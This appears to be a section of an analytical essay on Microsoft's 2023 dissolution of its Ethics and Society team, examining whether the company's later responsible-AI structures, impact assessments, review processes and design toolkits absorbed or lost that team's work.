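Since 2023 Microsoft has expanded its AI rules and product reviews well beyond what a team of 30 could have handled. There is much less evidence that anyone took over the Ethics and Society team's interviews with people a product might affect, or its practice of suggesting alternative designs to engineers while they were still building. Microsoft therefore seems to have absorbed part of the team's work but lost some of the work that depended on designers and user researchers.

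### The arguments in 2023

Crampton made the company's case in a post on Microsoft's blog on 1 May 2023, seven weeks after the closure became public. She wrote that "a single team or a single discipline" would not meet the company's objectives. Microsoft had instead put senior leaders in charge of responsible AI in each core business group and trained a large network of champions. By her account, nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and former members of Ethics and Society had taken their expertise into user research and design teams. Microsoft had also invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which included GPT-4.

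The best argument for this arrangement is that Microsoft had outgrown the team. The company had more than 200,000 employees, and a team of 30 could join only a small fraction of its projects. Having a separate ethics team may also lead other employees to leave ethics to it. In its statement to Platformer, Microsoft pointed to its growing numbers and said that "all of us at Microsoft" were accountable for applying the AI principles. It also thanked Ethics and Society for its "trailblazing work".

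Platformer reported that three other groups at Microsoft were still working on responsible AI, but current and former employees said the company had lost the only team dedicated to tying its AI principles to product design. One employee described "a foundational gap" in the user experience and "holistic design" of AI products, and said the closure had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

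The "holistic" view matters because a specialist inside one product group can easily miss a problem that comes from combining components. With the meeting-room device that Lane's researchers studied, a speech group could have checked the transcription for errors and a vision group could have checked the face recognition, and both components could have passed. Neither check would have shown that the two together might make junior staff talk less.

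Embedded specialists may also find it harder to object if they report to the person whose schedule the objection would delay. But Ethics and Society also had limited independence, since it was part of engineering and an engineering vice president closed it.

Joanna Bryson had doubted that the effort would last without the central team, but the formal structure has lasted so far. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in September, describes much the same arrangement as Crampton did. The Responsible AI Council meets quarterly under Smith, the company's president, and Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business. Leaders in each division implement policy changes, and champions in the product groups help with daily work. Bryson may still prove right about the quality of the work, which can't be judged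 from the formal structure.

### What the headcounts leave out

Crampton did not say how many former members of Ethics and Society joined user research and design teams, or whether they still worked on ethics there. A researcher who had interviewed voice actors about consent might have continued that work in her new job, or might have switched to studying whether customers liked a menu. In the second case, Microsoft would have kept her expertise, but her work on consent would have ended.

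The seven people who lost their jobs were equal in number to about 5 per cent of Crampton's 129 full-time staff, and the team at its largest was equal to nearly a quarter. The October 2022 transfers therefore mattered more than the final layoffs, and what happened to the transferred staff is harder to trace.

Crampton said the total had grown since 2017, but she gave no earlier figure. She also counted people in policy, engineering, research and sales together, without saying how many worked in each. If Microsoft had lost 20 user researchers and hired 20 policy specialists, the total would be the same, but the company would have fewer people to find out what a narrator thinks of having her voice copied. The figure of about 220 part-time staff is even harder to interpret, because responsible AI being "a core part of their jobs" could mean three days a week or one afternoon.

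Even a perfect count would measure only Microsoft's total effort. The employees complained about a particular kind of effort, so they could be right even if the total rose.

### Who helps product teams now

Several groups at Microsoft now show product teams how to apply the company's AI principles. Champions and other responsible AI experts advise product teams, and policy staff, engineers and researchers together write guidance that turns company rules into engineering tasks. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme for capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as chatbots that remember earlier conversations and AI agents that operate a computer. Microsoft says the programme's staff give early advice based on the AI principles to teams developing these products. This work is close to the Ethics and Society team's old task of creating rules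 where there were none, and it is the best evidence that part of that team's function survived.

Some of the team's concerns also became company rules. Its researchers had studied how to tell listeners that a voice is synthetic. The 2022 version of the Responsible AI Standard required teams to consider disclosure for any system that generates audio, images or video that people could mistake for real. In 2026 Microsoft added a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires techniques to prevent chatbots from behaving too much like people and sets boundaries to help users avoid emotional entanglement. These rules may have had other origins, but they deal with the sort of design question the team used to raise.

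The Impact Assessment is a more obvious successor, because it contains a table of stakeholders, benefits and harms. The 2022 Standard required an assessment for every AI system. In its guide, Microsoft (2022) illustrates the process with a fictional system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The team assessing the system first lists every use it can think of, including unwelcome ones, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a stay that exceeds the prediction. For each intended use, it then considers ten kinds of stakeholder, including end users, the people the system makes predictions about, bystanders and malicious actors.

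Next, the fictional team uses questions based on the AI principles to write down how each stakeholder might benefit or suffer. It considers emergency patients separately from patients with scheduled surgery, because the system has no medical history for some emergency patients and may predict their stays less accurately. While answering a question about transparency, the team also notices that staff who misunderstand a prediction could give a patient too little time in a bed to recover.

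This is close to Harms Modeling, and in some ways better. A team could finish a Harms Modeling session and never look at the results again. In the Impact Assessment template, which Microsoft (2022) released with the guide, the team copies each harm into a summary, along with any relevant requirement of the Standard and first ideas for a remedy. The team must review the document at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

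The template's harm tables leave out Harms Modeling's ratings, so they are less useful for deciding which problem to tackle first. They also leave out the question of what each stakeholder values, which was part of Microsoft's older method. A narrator, for example, might care most about choosing which books use her voice, and a team that goes straight to harms may never think of that.

The larger difference from the team's work is who takes part. Microsoft's guide tells teams to fill in the table by holding sessions with colleagues who have different expertise. In its hospital example, the participants decide what matters to patients without talking to any. Elsewhere, the guide accepts interviews, focus groups and shadowing as evidence that a system solves its intended problem. For the final sign-off, at minimum, a program manager checks that the document is complete, and reviewers confirm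 that people with different expertise "within the team" contributed. A product team could therefore complete the table without meeting any of the people listed in it. Ethics and Society's researchers talked to voice actors themselves. The Impact Assessment gives a team a place to record what such people say, but the team still needs someone to talk to them.

Microsoft released the Impact Assessment guide and template in June 2022, after what it called "a multi-year effort". It did not break up Ethics and Society until October, so it did not create the assessment as a replacement after the team's closure. The form might have made part of the team's work unnecessary, or the team might have been helping people to use it well. Completed assessments from before and after March 2023 would be better evidence of whether the work was absorbed, particularly if they showed how often product teams had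 consulted the people they listed.

Microsoft still consults the public. Its 2026 report describes a youth council and workshops where teenagers helped write guidance for their peers on AI companions. The company also designed language technology with communities in East Africa and South Asia. These projects are in the spirit of Community Jury, and the work with communities has a wider reach than most of what Ethics and Society is known to have done. But helping to write guidance for teenagers is different from a session where affected people question a product team about something it is about to release.

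Much of the newer work concerns technical failures and attacks. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modeling for AI agents, where the dangers include an agent misusing a tool or an attacker planting false information in its memory. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), a summary of the programme, calls for attention to whole systems, including the interactions among agents, tools, data and people. But the controls it describes are mostly technical, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, and would do little for the junior employee who stops talking in a recorded meeting.

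Bing Image Creator offers a more direct comparison, because Ethics and Society examined it in 2022 and warned about artists' livelihoods. The product now uses Microsoft's own image model, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft reports that the model's developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. Developers should probably deal with those first, but harm to artists is not on the list. Microsoft may be handling it at a later stage, since it already lets living artists ask for limits on the use of their names. Still, the omission is what one would expect if the company had kept its safety testing and lost some of the people who asked about livelihoods.

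### Who can stop a product

Ethics and Society had no known power to stop a launch, so closing it did not remove one. The Office of Responsible AI already had formal control. Under the 2022 rules, product teams had to report sensitive uses to that office, which also defined the uses that Microsoft restricted.

The growth in the office's reviews is the strongest support for Crampton's argument about scale. Up to January 2021, Microsoft handled about 130 sensitive cases a year. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it handled more than 450, according to the company's 2026 report, and staff also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. A team of 30 would have had to review more than 80 of those products and features per member, about one every three working days. It could not have done that and also spent months with voice actors.

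To review that many products, Microsoft has employees answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and an automated system then directs them to the requirements for their product. This is a sensible way to sort thousands of cases, and Microsoft has added quality checks, but a questionnaire works best for problems its designers expected. Lo asked product teams to imagine everything that could go wrong in order to find problems that nobody had written a question about.

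The number of reviews also does not measure how many products Microsoft changed, delayed or cancelled. A review can end in refusal, as it did for the California police department that wanted facial recognition. But the company describes the office's role in sensitive cases as oversight and guidance, a description that does not specify who decides when a product leader disagrees.

Such a dispute could presumably reach the Responsible AI Council, which Scott leads with Smith. When Montgomery broke up Ethics and Society, he cited demands for speed from Scott and one other executive. Scott has the seniority to make engineers comply with a safeguard, which the team never had, but he also has strong reasons to want the product out on time.

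### What happened to the tools

The Responsible Innovation Toolkit stayed online for at least a year and a half after Microsoft eliminated the team. In October 2024 its page still listed Judgment Call, Harms Modeling and Community Jury. By July 2025 Microsoft had renamed the subject "responsible engineering" and removed Judgment Call and Community Jury from the page. It kept Harms Modeling, but now called it "an informal framework". The page was much the same in May 2026. The two missing tools were also absent from the relevant part of the table of contents for Microsoft's guidance for software architects. Their old pages may still exist at their original addresses, but a reader browsing the section would no longer find them.

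The removal came at least 19 months after the layoffs, so it was probably not an immediate result of them. It seems more likely that Microsoft neglected the toolkit and later cleared it away. At launch, the team promised to add practices regularly, but the 2024 page had only the original three and a link to advice on sustainability. Without the team, there may have been nobody with a reason to extend the toolkit or to defend it when someone reorganised the site.

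Microsoft kept Harms Modeling, the team's tool that most resembles ordinary engineering. Developers can do it on their own and finish with a table, while Judgment Call needs a group willing to act out other people's complaints and Community Jury needs members of the public. But in March 2026 the company's main public list of tools, its *Tools and practices* page, included none of the three. It offered the Impact Assessment, advice on attacking one's own AI systems to find weaknesses, and many software packages. It also included an inclusive design method and a toolkit for planning "human-centered AI systems", so Microsoft had not given up on design guidance altogether. Public web pages are only indirect evidence of what Microsoft does internally, and its employees may still play Judgment Call.

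Outside Microsoft, people have continued to use and adapt the tools. Seo and colleagues based their 2026 classroom exercise on Judgment Call, and a design-ethics website still explains how to play Ballard and colleagues' game. The civictech.guide directory marks the game as "Active" and gives the address of its former Microsoft page. The label may only mean that nobody has updated the entry, so it is no better evidence of use than the OECD's catalogue.

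The machine learning researcher Hilde Weerts adapted Harms Modeling into her *List of Harms*, which groups entries by the moral value at stake, such as safety, and puts the hazard and the harm in separate columns. In one entry, the hazard is an inaccurate system and the harm is injury. The entry gives the example of a patient who receives unnecessary treatment after a wrong diagnosis. Separating the two columns avoids the confusion between causes and harms that Pownall and Kanayama criticised in one of Microsoft's own taxonomies.
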